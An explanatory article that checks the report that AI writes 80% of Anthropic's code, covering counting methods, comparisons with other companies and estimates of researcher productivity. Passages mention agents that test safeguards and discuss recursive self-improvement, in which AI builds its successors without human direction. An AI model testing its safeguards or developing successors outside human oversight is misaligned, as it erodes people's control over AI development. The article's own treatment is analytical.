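# The report that 80% of Claude's codebase is AI-written: how to check it and what follows from it

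## What was reported, and what the words mean

Claude is a family of large language models, AI systems that take in text and produce text, including computer code. Anthropic, a company in San Francisco, develops Claude and sells access to it. Anthropic's engineers also use Claude, often to write the software that the company uses to build and run its models. In 2026, Claude's share of that work became news because an AI that does most of the programming at an AI company might be on its way to developing later AIs by itself.

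One version of the story comes from Walsh (2026), *AI self-improvement tests the limits of human control*, an editorial that the technology site Cybernews ran on 5 November. Cybernews wrote in its summary that "80% of Claude's codebase is reportedly AI-written", and in the same sentence mentioned agents that test safeguards and concerns about AI self-improvement. An agent here is an AI model that carries out a task in many steps on its own. A safeguard is a technical or organisational limit on what an agent can do, such as restricted internet access or a rule that a person must approve certain actions.

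That sentence links a count of code to a worry about where AI development is heading, and then to how agents behave. Either the count or the worry could be right without the other, so each needs its own evidence.

In *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published on 4 June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote that Claude was the author of "more than 80% of the code we merge into Anthropic's codebase" as of May 2026. The figure is first-hand, but it is also a company's count of its own private code.

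The 80% figure was five months old when Cybernews used it, and newer figures were already in print. Anthropic filed for a stock-market listing on 26 October, and the next day the French trade publication LeMagIT ran the headline *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) ("90% of Claude's code is now written by Claude"). TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026) traced the figure to an amended filing of 2 November, in which Anthropic said Claude made over 90% of contributions to the company's code in September. So the Cybernews number was, if anything, too low. It is harder to say how much the share rose over the summer, because Anthropic had noted in June that its leaders' public estimates were already 90% or more, on a looser count that included scripts and experimental code.

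### How the June paper was reported

The figure has been worded loosely since it was first reported, though some of the first reports were careful. Fortune (2026) referred to code merged into the company's codebase, and James (2026), in *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected*, also used the word "merged". On the same day, 5 June, Stan (2026) used the headline *Claude writes 80% of its code, calls for AI pause*, in which "its" could mean Anthropic's or Claude's. The accompanying summary specified Anthropic's production code, meaning the code that runs in live services. Four days later, the headline of Ghosh (2026), *80% Code Used In Claude Is Written By Claude, Claims Anthopic*, mistakenly applied the figure to the code used in Claude, although the summary correctly referred to new code merged into the company's codebase.

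Some coverage also made the paper's policy message sound less conditional than it was. Fortune reported that Anthropic was urging an industrywide pause in AI development, and Stan's headline also referred to a call for a pause. Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing, and that it expected to do so itself if the other leading developers did the same in a way that others could verify. *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) came closer, summarizing the message as being about preparing for a coordinated slowdown.

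Fortune also reported that Anthropic was worth almost $1 trillion at the time and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Later coverage tends to leave this out. A company in that position has a motive to make its product look powerful, which is a good reason to check the number but not evidence that it is wrong.

### Claude and the code around it

Taken literally, "Claude's codebase" does not refer to anything, because the Claude that answers users' questions is a neural network, a long series of arithmetic operations that uses a huge set of stored numbers called weights. Software turns the user's text into numbers and combines them with the weights, layer after layer, until it has a probability for each possible next piece of text. It then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

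Nobody writes the weights line by line. They start out as random numbers, and a training program adjusts them. The program gives the network a stretch of text, lets it predict what comes next, and expresses how wrong the prediction was as a single number, the loss L. For each weight w it then calculates which way a small change would reduce the loss, and moves the weight slightly in that direction:

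$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

The factor η sets the size of each step. After a very large number of these steps, across billions of weights, the network can write a working program, but no engineer could identify which weights make this possible. Later rounds of training reward good answers instead of correct predictions, but they also change the weights in small steps.

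People write the code around the weights, or have an AI write it. This code includes the training program, the programs that collect and filter the training data, the tests that measure what a finished model can do, and the apps through which customers reach it. A codebase is all the source code that an organisation keeps and builds its software from, and the codebase in the June paper belongs to Anthropic. Two examples from Anthropic illustrate its range. Claude produced more than 800 fixes for errors in the interface through which customers' programs call the model, and it found the debugging setting that was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs.

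"Claude wrote 80% of Claude" is false, because the model's weights contain no lines of code for anyone to have written. Much of the code Claude does write also has no effect on the next Claude. Repairing a billing page, for example, doesn't change the weights. But a change to the training code can alter how the next model learns, so AI-written code affects later models through training. Anthropic gave one figure for the whole codebase, without separating training code from the rest, so nobody can work out from it how much of the code that shapes new models was written by Claude.

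Cybernews makes a second slip with the phrase "80% of the codebase", which suggests 80% of all the code, including code from years ago. Anthropic's figure covers only new code as it comes in.

### From bug report to merged code

"Merging" code means adding it to the shared codebase after it has passed the required checks. Anthropic gives "The export button isn't working, please fix it" as an example of a request a new employee might have to handle. An engineer could pass that request to a coding agent, an AI model that repeatedly edits files and runs code and tests, with little or no human input between steps.

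The agent searches the codebase for the code behind the button, runs it and gets an error. The cause might be that a colleague renamed a function last week and the button still calls the old name. The agent corrects the name. It also writes a short test that presses the button and checks that it produces a file, then runs all the tests for that part of the product. One fails because a second button has the same fault. The agent corrects that too, runs the tests again, and they pass.

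The agent has been working on a separate copy, so the shared codebase is still unchanged. The agent now opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the change. It shows the new lines beside the old ones so that others can see what would be different. During code review, someone other than the author reads the proposal and either approves it or sends it back. Reviewers used to be colleagues, but at Anthropic an automated Claude reviewer now also checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they can merge. Once the change is approved, the engineer or the agent merges it, and the next version of the product has a working export button.

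Perhaps a dozen lines of merged code have changed, and the engineer typed one sentence. Because Claude produced those lines, they raise the AI-written share, which is the fraction of merged lines in a period that the company attributes to an AI model. They would have counted the same way if the engineer had found the fault and dictated the repair word for word. "Written by Claude" means that Claude produced the text of the code. A line count doesn't record who noticed the problem or who decided that the repair was good enough.

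### How Anthropic's staff came to work this way

For roughly its first two years, Anthropic worked like any other technology company, with people typing code on laptops. Anthropic says the next stage began in 2023, when staff started asking chatbots for short pieces of code and copying the answers into their editors. Engineers still had to run the code themselves and, if it failed, copy the error message back to the chatbot and ask again.

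Claude Code removed that step. Anthropic released it in February 2025 as a research preview, an early version for people to try, and it let the model work on files directly and run the results. Before the release, Claude's share of merged code was in the low single digits, according to Anthropic, so the climb to more than 80% took about fifteen months. The number of lines each engineer merged per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, despite two years of chatbots, and began to rise in 2025, once Claude was running code instead of only suggesting it. The rise became steeper in 2026, when the models started to work alone for longer stretches.

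By the time of the June paper, Anthropic had reached a stage in which agents work for hours and hand parts of the job to other agents. One employee told colleagues that they hadn't written any code themselves in about five months. It is hard to imagine anyone on a programming team saying that in 2024, though this is one person's experience and Anthropic selected it for publication.

*Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report on a company announcement in September, gives more recent figures. By August Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's model research and development, up from none in February. "Leading" here means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while people supervise. For about 90% of the work Anthropic used the weaker word "collaboration", meaning that Claude does large chunks of it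 under close human direction. The November filing also gives a figure of 90%, but that is a share of code. Around 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at the company in August, and Huamani states that the model was not yet working completely autonomously.

### Recursive self-improvement

In the last stage of Anthropic's timeline, dated only "20XX?", agents build and train new models themselves. This is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own more capable successor without people directing the steps. It is recursive because the successor could then do the same. On the day the paper came out, Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quoted Clark describing it as each version of Claude building the next with no human involvement.

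The paper states, "We are not there yet, and recursive self-improvement is not inevitable," then warns that it could arrive sooner than most institutions are ready for. Anthropic identified judgement as what is missing. Claude could match or outperform skilled people at carrying out an experiment that someone had already specified, but it was still well behind them at choosing which goals to pursue. People disagree about whether that gap will close, and the 80% figure does little to settle the question because it counts code and not the decisions behind it.

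"Not there yet" dates from June, and in November Anthropic announced what sounds much like a reversal. The company's safety policy contains a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the wording through successive versions of the stock-market filing. On 2 November Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, five days after the Cybernews editorial, it announced that it had met it. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

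The threshold is easier to meet than recursive self-improvement. A company can meet it by making, or expecting to make, two years' worth of progress in one, if AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the gain and the trend looks likely to speed up further. People could still be choosing every project. Some of the coverage conflated the two. TecStudio presented the threshold as Anthropic's definition of recursive self-improvement, but correctly added that crossing it need not mean full autonomy. The same article reported that Anthropic did not expect to be able to use Claude to develop successive generations of leading models without significant human oversight.

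A single model would also meet the policy's threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which is closer to what most people would picture. Zinner quotes the company's 9 November technical report on Claude Mythos 5.2, in which Anthropic judged that the model did not seem close to doing this. A system that could build its successor unaided would presumably need at least that ability.

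## Checking what the 80% counts

In the third footnote of the June paper, Anthropic defined its figure as the share of lines merged to production that it can attribute to Claude:

$$\text{AI-written share} = \frac{\text{merged lines attributed to Claude}}{\text{all merged lines}}$$

Anthropic called the result conservative for two reasons, one on each side of the fraction line.

The numerator of the 80% figure, the amount of code credited to Claude, depends on records. When someone saves a change, the system that stores the code records who made it, and a coding agent can add its own name. Anthropic acknowledged that its attribution has gaps but didn't list them. One likely gap is code copied from a chat. If an engineer asks Claude a question in a chat window and pastes ten lines of the answer into a file, the records list only the engineer, even though Claude wrote those lines.

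The total includes code that neither a person nor Claude wrote. Programmers have long used tools that produce code by fixed rules. For example, a tool might turn a thirty-line description of a data format into six hundred lines that read and write that format. Those lines count toward the total, so they lower Claude's share just as if a person had typed them.

Suppose 1,000 lines go into production in a week and 800 are recorded as Claude's. Of the other 200, say a rule-following tool wrote 50 and Claude wrote 30 that weren't recorded as its work. Excluding the tool's output leaves 950 lines, of which Claude wrote 830, or 87%. Anthropic didn't give the size of either group, so the real correction could be one percentage point or ten.

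Other errors could make the figure too high, and Anthropic mentioned none of these. If an engineer rewrites half of what Claude produced before merging it, a label on the whole change gives Claude too much credit. So does counting the rule-following tool's six hundred lines as Claude's because Claude ran the tool. Counting lines also favours whoever writes longer code. If Claude uses forty lines for something an engineer would do in fifteen, its share rises even though it did no extra work. So "conservative" is fair for the two errors Anthropic named, but the true share could still be below 80%.

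The gaps also affect the trend. Before Claude Code, staff pasted in code from chatbots, which is the kind most likely to go unrecorded, so the starting figure may be too low. Better record-keeping therefore probably explains some of the rise to 80%, but not much of it, because chatbots supplied short snippets and agents now write entire files.

### The 90% version

The looser count behind the leaders' 90% also includes scripts and experimental code. A script is a short program for a single job, such as plotting how a training run went. Few people review or maintain such code, so there is little reason to write it by hand. If we add 1,000 lines of scripts, all written by Claude, to the 1,000 production lines in the example, Claude wrote 1,800 of the 2,000 lines, or 90%.

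Both numbers can be right, but they are easy to mix up. The Decoder's article on the paper put "over 90" in the headline and more than 80% of production code in the text. The 90% in the November filing differs from both because it is a share of "contributions", which could mean lines or whole changes. If it means changes, a two-line repair counts as much as a new program.

### New code and the whole codebase

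Suppose people have written 100 units of code over the years. The company adds 50 more, and AI writes 80% of those. AI has now written 40 units out of 150, or 27% of the whole. With H for the older, human-written code, N for the new code and s for the AI-written share of the new code, the AI-written part of the whole is:

$$\frac{sN}{H+N}$$

If AI writes a steady 80% of new code, its share of the whole codebase reaches half only after the company adds 167 units to the 100 that people had written in its entire history. The share stays below 80% unless someone deletes the old code.

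Developers also delete code. If the 50 new units replace 50 old ones, the total stays at 100 and AI's share is 40%. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, wrote in December 2025 that he had added about 40,000 lines and removed about 38,000 in thirty days, with Claude writing every line, so the code he worked on grew by only about 2,000 lines.

Anthropic's paper doesn't give the size of the company's codebase or the amount of old code deleted, so readers can't work out from it what share of the whole codebase is AI-written. That share could be well above 27%, because the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. At that pace, the same number of engineers add as much code in a quarter as they used to in two years.

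Like Cybernews, Ghosh's headline and LeMagIT's 90% headline apply the share of new code to the whole codebase. Stan's "writes 80% of its code" is a milder case because "writes" can refer to new code, though many readers will take it to mean the whole codebase.

Another misreading treats the 80% as a share of engineers instead of a share of code. State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* corrected a widely shared post claiming that 80% of the company's engineers had "moved to agents". The two shares can differ, because a few heavy users could produce most of a company's AI-written code, or every engineer could use an agent and still write half the code by hand.

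### Amodei's prediction and Greenblatt's check

Some readers distrust the number because of an earlier prediction. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. Programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and make the overall design decisions, he said. He didn't say whose code he meant.

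Six months later Amodei said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic. Only the top of that range meets the 90% he had predicted. Then, in an interview with Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, he called the prediction "absolutely true" within Anthropic and a number of companies it works with. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all the code at Anthropic, Amodei said it did on many teams, but "not uniformly". Several articles reported his first answer without this qualification.

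That October, in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt examined the claim and concluded that it was false. Greenblatt charitably applied Amodei's prediction to Anthropic alone. The count covered lines merged into a codebase that other employees might use or that the company might deploy. It excluded code that models produce during their own training, synthetic data, and probably one-off code that nobody merges. Code that people would never have got round to writing still counted if it was the sort of thing they might write.

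On that definition, AI wrote around 90% of merged lines on a minority of teams, but the company-wide average was "more like 50%". Greenblatt put the share closer to 90% than to 50% when counting all code that was at all useful, including one-off scripts.

Greenblatt based these estimates on Amodei's public remarks, a claim of 90% by an Anthropic employee at a conference, and private conversations with employees, without access to the company's records. Still, they showed the same gap between merged code and all code that Anthropic described in its footnote the following June. That makes the footnote more believable as an explanation of the two numbers, and less likely to be an after-the-fact excuse.

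The 2026 figures suggest that Amodei was right that AI would write most of the code, but expected it too soon. Anthropic reported that AI wrote more than 80% of merged lines in May 2026, fourteen months after his prediction, and over 90% of contributions in September, eighteen months after it. If the two counts are comparable, Anthropic passed 90% up to a year after the end of Amodei's three-to-six-month window. Greenblatt's estimate of nine to fifteen months was closer, though perhaps also slightly early.

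The step from 80% to 90% is larger than it looks, because it raises the number of lines by Claude for every line from another source from four to nine. Going from Greenblatt's 50% to 80% raised it from one to four.

Figures for single teams and products tend to be higher than the company average, as Greenblatt found and as Cherny's month of entirely AI-written code illustrates. People who build a coding agent have good reason to use it for everything, partly to find its faults. A figure from such a team is therefore a poor estimate for the rest of the company, and even less reliable for other companies.

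### Other companies' figures

Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have made similar-sounding statements, but each company counted something different. The statements below are more than a year old, so they can't show where the companies stand now.

| Company and date | Figure | What the company counted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google, June 2024 | 50% | Characters accepted from AI suggestions, as a share of those plus characters typed by hand |
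| Google, October 2024 | More than 25% | New code that AI generated and engineers then reviewed and accepted |
| Microsoft, April 2025 | 20% to 30% | Code in the company's repositories, for some projects |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Nearly all | Engineers who use Codex, the company's coding agent |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | More than 80% | Lines merged to production and attributed to Claude |

Google's two figures show how much the result depends on the counting method. The 50% comes from autocomplete, where an editor offers the rest of a line and the engineer presses a key to accept it. An engineer who types twenty characters and accepts twenty more scores 50%, even if they later delete the whole line. The calculation leaves out pasted text. Four months later Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, gave a figure about half as large for new code, though Google's use of AI had almost certainly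 not halved in that time.

Microsoft's number was a spoken estimate by its chief executive, Satya Nadella, who introduced it with "maybe". Taken literally, it covered all the code in the company's repositories, not just new code. OpenAI's figure is a share of people, so it can't be compared with a share of lines.

In late 2024, Google reported that AI wrote more than a quarter of its new code, while Anthropic's share was in the low single digits. The gap more likely arose because Google's count included small accepted suggestions and Anthropic's missed pasted code than because Google was further ahead.

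According to an Associated Press report on ABC News about Anthropic's September announcement, the company urged other developers to publish similar metrics regularly, using a public method, so that people could compare the numbers over time and potentially across companies. However, those metrics concern Claude's part in research and development. A common way of counting code would need its own rules for pasted text, generated files and throwaway scripts.

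### Whether the figure is marketing

Anthropic had a lot to gain from an impressive number in June. On 1 June, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement for a public share offering. The paper came out three days later. Rentier Digital, a technology blog, put both dates in one timeline but noted that the paper came from the Anthropic Institute, not corporate communications.

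Investors did pick up the figure. PitchBook's analyst note *Anthropic* (2026) used the 80% and the rise in code output as internal evidence for the value of Claude Code, which Anthropic sells. The incentive also extends beyond Claude Code. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interpreted the October filing as making recursive self-improvement the core of the business plan, with Anthropic telling investors that it would lose to its rivals without it. Under that plan, a high AI-written share is a sign of progress towards the company's main goal.

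However, Anthropic led with 80% rather than its leaders' figure of 90%. It also wrote that lines of code measure quantity over quality, that the rise in output almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and that Claude remains well behind people at choosing goals. A company interested only in impressing investors would have little reason to do either.

The caveats don't settle the matter, because the two that apply to the 80% itself both imply that the true share is higher. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, saw both motives in the paper, which *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes him as describing as containing "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs". His description seems about right, and the share sale may explain why Anthropic drew attention to the number.

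Greenblatt's criticism was more specific. After comparing Amodei's remarks with what employees said, Redwood Research advised against putting much trust in Amodei's offhand statements on this subject. It asked Anthropic to publish the share in a more formal document and state exactly what it included. The June footnote meets part of that request by specifying the unit and explaining the 90% version, but it leaves out how the attribution works, how the share varies between teams and how large the known gaps are.

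The later figure of over 90% appears in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A company can be liable to investors for a materially false statement in a securities filing, which is a reason to give the figure more weight than a remark in an interview. But its inclusion in the filing doesn't show that anyone has verified it, and the cover carries the standard notice that no regulator has passed judgment on the document's accuracy.

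Anthropic's paper cites no outside audit of the 80% figure. Greenblatt's check is the closest thing to one, but it predates the figure by seven months. METR, an independent nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, later received access to internal data, but used it to estimate how fast Anthropic's models are improving.

The 80% is therefore a plausible company figure with a reasonably clear definition, and the sceptic's earlier estimate fits the trend. If an outsider could audit just 400 merged lines, drawn at random, and establish whether AI wrote each one, the result would normally fall within about four percentage points of the true share.

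## Working out how much faster people work

An AI-written share of 80% is compatible with almost any change in speed. Suppose an engineer used to merge 100 lines of code a day. If the engineer still merges 100 lines and Claude writes 80 of them, the company gets the same amount of code for less typing. If the engineer types 100 lines as before and Claude adds 400, the share is also 80%, but the company gets five times as much code. Telling these cases apart requires the total amount of code as well as the share.

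### Eight times as much code

The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as many total lines per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher who analysed the figures, puts the multiple at 2.5 for the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 for the first quarter of 2026.

Anthropic itself cautions that the 8 overstates the gain in productivity. The 8 is also an average, so it may not describe a "typical" engineer. Anthropic's chart divides the code by the number of active contributors, meaning everyone who has contributed code in the past twelve months. If one engineer in ten merged 53 times as much as in 2024 and the other nine merged three times as much, the average would still be 8.

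Taken at face value, Claude's share and the growth in total output imply that people now write up to about 60% more code without Claude than they did in 2024, even though one employee at the company had gone five months without writing any. Call an engineer's daily output in 2024 one unit. Output is now 8 units, and Claude is credited with more than 80% of that, or at least 6.4 units, which leaves up to 1.6 for everything else. In 2024 Claude's recorded share was tiny, so everything else was close to 1 unit.

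More likely, people aren't writing most of the 1.6. It includes the output of rule-following tools, which tends to grow along with the rest of the codebase. If these tools produced a tenth of all lines in 2024 and their output has since grown eightfold, they account for 0.8 of the 1.6. Some of the rest will be Claude's work that the records missed. The 80% is also a minimum, and if the true share were 87.5%, the 1.6 would fall to 1, the same as in 2024. Engineers may be typing more than before because Claude has taken over chores such as tracking down errors, but Anthropic has published no evidence of this.

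So the two figures are consistent. Together they imply that Claude wrote about nine-tenths or more of the additional code.

### Amdahl's law

Writing code is only part of an engineer's job. The rest includes deciding what to build, interpreting results and talking to colleagues. Anthropic acknowledged this by citing Amdahl's law, a rule that computer scientists use to work out how much faster a whole process gets when only part of it speeds up. If a fraction p of the work goes s times as fast and the rest stays the same, then:

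$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

If coding fills half of an eight-hour day, even instant coding leaves four hours of other work, so the whole job can go at most twice as fast. If coding goes eight times as fast, it takes half an hour instead of four hours, and the day's work takes four and a half hours, a speed-up of 1.78 times. For someone who codes for only a quarter of the day, even instant coding gives a speed-up of just 1.33 times. The other work can also grow, and Anthropic found that human code review became a new bottleneck as more code came in.

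This is also why stories about single tasks are a poor guide to the whole job. Claude took about two hours to track down the setting that was crashing training jobs, which would normally take two or three days, but an engineer's week contains few tasks like that.

Amdahl's law applies to a fixed mix of tasks, though, and the mix at Anthropic has clearly changed. Engineers who did the same mix of work at most twice as fast would merge at most twice as much code, but code output rose eightfold. Staff must be producing more code for every meeting, decision and experiment than they did in 2024.

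How much faster they are working then depends on how useful the extra code is. If every line were as useful as in 2024, an engineer who still codes for four hours a day would do 32 hours' worth of coding and 4 hours of other work, which is 4.5 times as much as before. That is surely too high, because people presumably wrote the most useful code first. The answer should be between the 1.78 from Amdahl's law and 4.5.

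### Kwa's estimate

In July 2026 Kwa tried to estimate researcher uplift from code output alone. Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI raises one researcher's total useful work. An uplift of 2 means AI is as useful as letting the researcher do everything twice as fast, including thinking and sitting in meetings.

He began with the Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics for how two inputs combine to produce something. Let C be the amount of code a researcher produces, N the amount of everything else, and b the share of working time that went to coding before AI. The researcher's useful work is:

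$$Y = C^{\,b} N^{\,1-b}$$

Set C and N to 1 for 2024. Kwa assumed that AI helps with nothing except code, so N stays at 1 while C rises to M, the code output compared with 2024. The researcher uplift U is then:

$$U = M^{\,b}$$

With b = 0.5 and M = 8, U is the square root of 8, or 2.83. More code always helps in this model, but each equal improvement takes more code than the last. Each doubling of code raises useful work by 41%, and an eightfold rise is three doublings.

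The result depends heavily on b. Kwa chose 0.5 because it was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, and said he was quite unsure of it. The uplift would be exactly 2 if coding took up a third of a researcher's time before AI, and 4.3 if it took up 70%.

Kwa was also unsure how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. Sometimes it can't. Running twice as many experiments is of little use if nobody has time to interpret them. In other cases it can, as when engineers build both versions of a feature instead of debating which is better. Kwa therefore repeated the calculation with a more general formula, in which a number σ (sigma), the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one kind of work can replace the other. At σ = 1 it is the same as Cobb-Douglas. If AI makes each hour of coding g times as productive, then:

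$$U = \left[b\,g^{\sigma-1} + (1-b)\right]^{\frac{1}{\sigma-1}}, \qquad M = \frac{g^{\sigma}}{U^{\sigma-1}}$$

Anthropic hasn't published g. But M is 8, so for any value of σ one can solve the two equations for g and U. Kwa's results, still with b = 0.5, include these:

| σ | Coding productivity per hour (g) | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift (U) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 |
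| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

The uplift barely changes across the rows, although they describe very different workplaces. In the first row, coding is so quick and other work so pressing that people hardly code any more, while in the last they code nearly all day. When code is a poor replacement for other work, people move their time away from coding, so each remaining hour of coding must be enormously productive to yield eight times the code. When code is a good replacement, they move their time into coding, so a modest gain per hour is enough.

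For values of σ near 1, the two effects appear as two terms in a bracket:

$$\ln U \approx b \ln M + b(1-b)\left[\frac{(\ln M)^2}{2} - \ln M\right](\sigma - 1)$$

The bracket is zero when ln M = 2, which means M = e², or about 7.39. Anthropic's M of 8 happens to be close to this, so σ hardly matters now, but it will matter more if code output keeps rising. If M were 20, the same range of σ from 0.5 to 2 would give uplifts from 3.4 to 6.0. Anthropic could largely settle the value of σ by publishing the share of time its staff now spend coding, since each value implies a different share.

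At σ = 0, people need code and other work in fixed proportions, as in Amdahl's law. Code output then can't more than double, so Anthropic's eightfold rise rules that case out. Kwa also dismissed σ = 0.3, because people would have to be about 114 times as productive per hour of coding and spend only 3.5% of their time on it.

In a further version, Kwa dropped the assumption that AI speeds up all code equally. AI probably helps more with low-stakes code, such as a script that plots some results, than with high-stakes code, such as the program that trains a new model, where a mistake can ruin an expensive run. He assumed that the speed-up for high-stakes code is only the cube root of the speed-up for low-stakes code, and that neither kind can easily replace the other. If researchers used to divide their coding time evenly between the two, an output of 8 requires them to write low-stakes code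 22.6 times as fast and high-stakes code 2.8 times as fast, which gives an uplift of 2.49. The uplift ranges from 2.33 if low-stakes code took up 90% of coding time before AI to 2.66 if it took up 30%.

### What the extra lines are worth

All these calculations treat a line from 2026 as equal to a line of the same kind from 2024, which is probably the weakest part of the argument. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had experienced programmers do some tasks with AI and others without it, which gives a rough idea of how much wordier AI code is. According to Kwa, ten of the programmers had tasks of both kinds, and they wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines with AI as without it. He took 1.83 as the central estimate and called it sketchy.

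Dividing 8 by 1.83 gives about 4.4, and the square root of 4.4 is 2.1. Treating low-stakes and high-stakes code separately lowers the uplift to between 1.84 and 2.08. So an ordinary amount of wordiness is enough to bring Kwa's estimate down to about 2.

Kwa doubted that wordiness could explain much more than this. He argued that AI was already writing most of the code by the end of 2025, when output was 2.5 times the 2024 level, and that newer models don't seem much wordier than the ones in use then. The rise from 2.5 to 8 times should therefore be mostly real. Even if the earlier 2.5-fold rise came entirely from longer code, the later rise would still be 3.2-fold, which gives an uplift of 1.8 on the simple formula. Kwa acknowledged that code could become more bloated as people stop having time to read it, which would weaken this argument.

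Some of the new code also does things that nobody would have bothered to do by hand. Kwa and some of his colleagues call these Cadillac tasks. His examples from METR include a tool that draws all the dependencies between the tasks in a project, and redoing a project's entire statistical analysis for a single sanity check. If AI makes a task 25 times as fast and someone sensibly chooses to do it, then code that would have taken an hour by hand should be worth at least a 25th of an hour's ordinary coding. A line count gives this code full weight even if it is worth no more than that.

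Anthropic's 800 fixes for interface errors illustrate the difficulty. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, since they cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. But Anthropic says the work wouldn't have happened without Claude, so it was presumably worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's time.

Kwa's model also assumes that people divide their time in whatever way produces the most research. He conceded that they may not, because writing code with AI can be more fun than other work.

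Kwa's own central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5. He notes that others at METR disagree, and that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did. The algebra is sound, and the dispute is over the assumptions. Nate Rush, a lead author on the 2025 trial, agreed that an uplift of 2 was plausible but thought Kwa had concluded too much from a single metric. Rush suggested AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it might have very little value, in which case the real increase in code would be closer to 2.5 times. Kwa's simple formula would then give an uplift of 1.6.

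The uplift could also be higher. If AI made everything besides coding go 1.3 times as fast, Kwa's 2.83 would become 3.22. The eightfold figure by itself seems to support an uplift of anywhere from 1.5 to 3, with 2 as a reasonable single estimate.

### What staff report and what experiments find

Anthropic also polled 130 employees on its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent estimated that they produced about 4 times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company was then using internally, as they would without AI. The question was about the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude most Cadillac tasks. Anthropic thought the estimate was plausible but expected the true figure for March to be somewhat lower. In an earlier survey, Anthropic employees had reported being 1.5 times as productive.

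Greenblatt's guess in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (April 2026) was much lower, an uplift of about 1.55, held with low confidence. Greenblatt also thought that well-informed Anthropic employees would say something closer to 1.5 than to 4. Anthropic had said little by then about what it had asked, and an answer of 4 can mean several things. Someone might mean that last week's work would have taken four weeks without AI, which overstates the benefit if part of that work was only worth doing because AI made it quick. Or they might mean that AI is as good as having four times as many staff. That is worth less than having the same staff work four times as fast, because a larger team spends more time coordinating.

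METR (2026) tried to separate speed from value in a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April. Respondents reported that AI sped up their work by a median of 3 times, but three different questions about how much more valuable it made their work gave medians between 1.4 and 2. A researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of two days works much faster, but adds little value if the dashboard hardly matters to the project. If Anthropic's staff were thinking mainly of speed, a similar ratio of value to speed would reduce their figure of 4 to between 1.9 and 2.7, which is close to Kwa's range.

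Even the answers about value may be too high. METR looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two of the questions. It could see the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, possibly because they knew how badly people had judged such gains in the past. The sample is also a problem, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part.

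METR had already criticised an Anthropic staff survey in its May 2026 review of a company risk report. It wrote that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions (METR, 2026).

The main reason to distrust self-reports is the 2025 trial. Becker and colleagues recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years, and took 246 real tasks from those projects. For each task, they randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI. The programmers defined the tasks beforehand, so nobody could look more productive by writing longer code. They expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and after the study they believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI. Experts in economics and machine learning had forecast cuts of 39% and 38%.

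The trial is out of date as a measurement of how useful AI is. The programmers mostly used a code editor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, models from before coding agents could work alone for hours. They also knew their projects extremely well, which left less for AI to add. Their misjudgement of their own speed is more likely to carry over to 2026. If they could be wrong about whether AI had made them faster or slower at tasks they had just done, Anthropic's staff could easily be wrong about how much they would produce without AI.

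METR started a successor study in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) announced in February that it was redesigning the study because the results had become unreliable. More and more programmers refused to do half of their work without AI. The pay had also dropped from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably contributed to the problem. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they were holding back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. Others ran several agents at once or did something else while an agent worked, so they couldn't say how long each task had taken.

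The raw results suggest a modest speed-up. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for programmers who had been in the first trial (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for new recruits (15% less to 9% more). *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside reanalysis, found a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% for tasks that the programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially. METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound, because the people and tasks with the most to gain were missing from the experiment.

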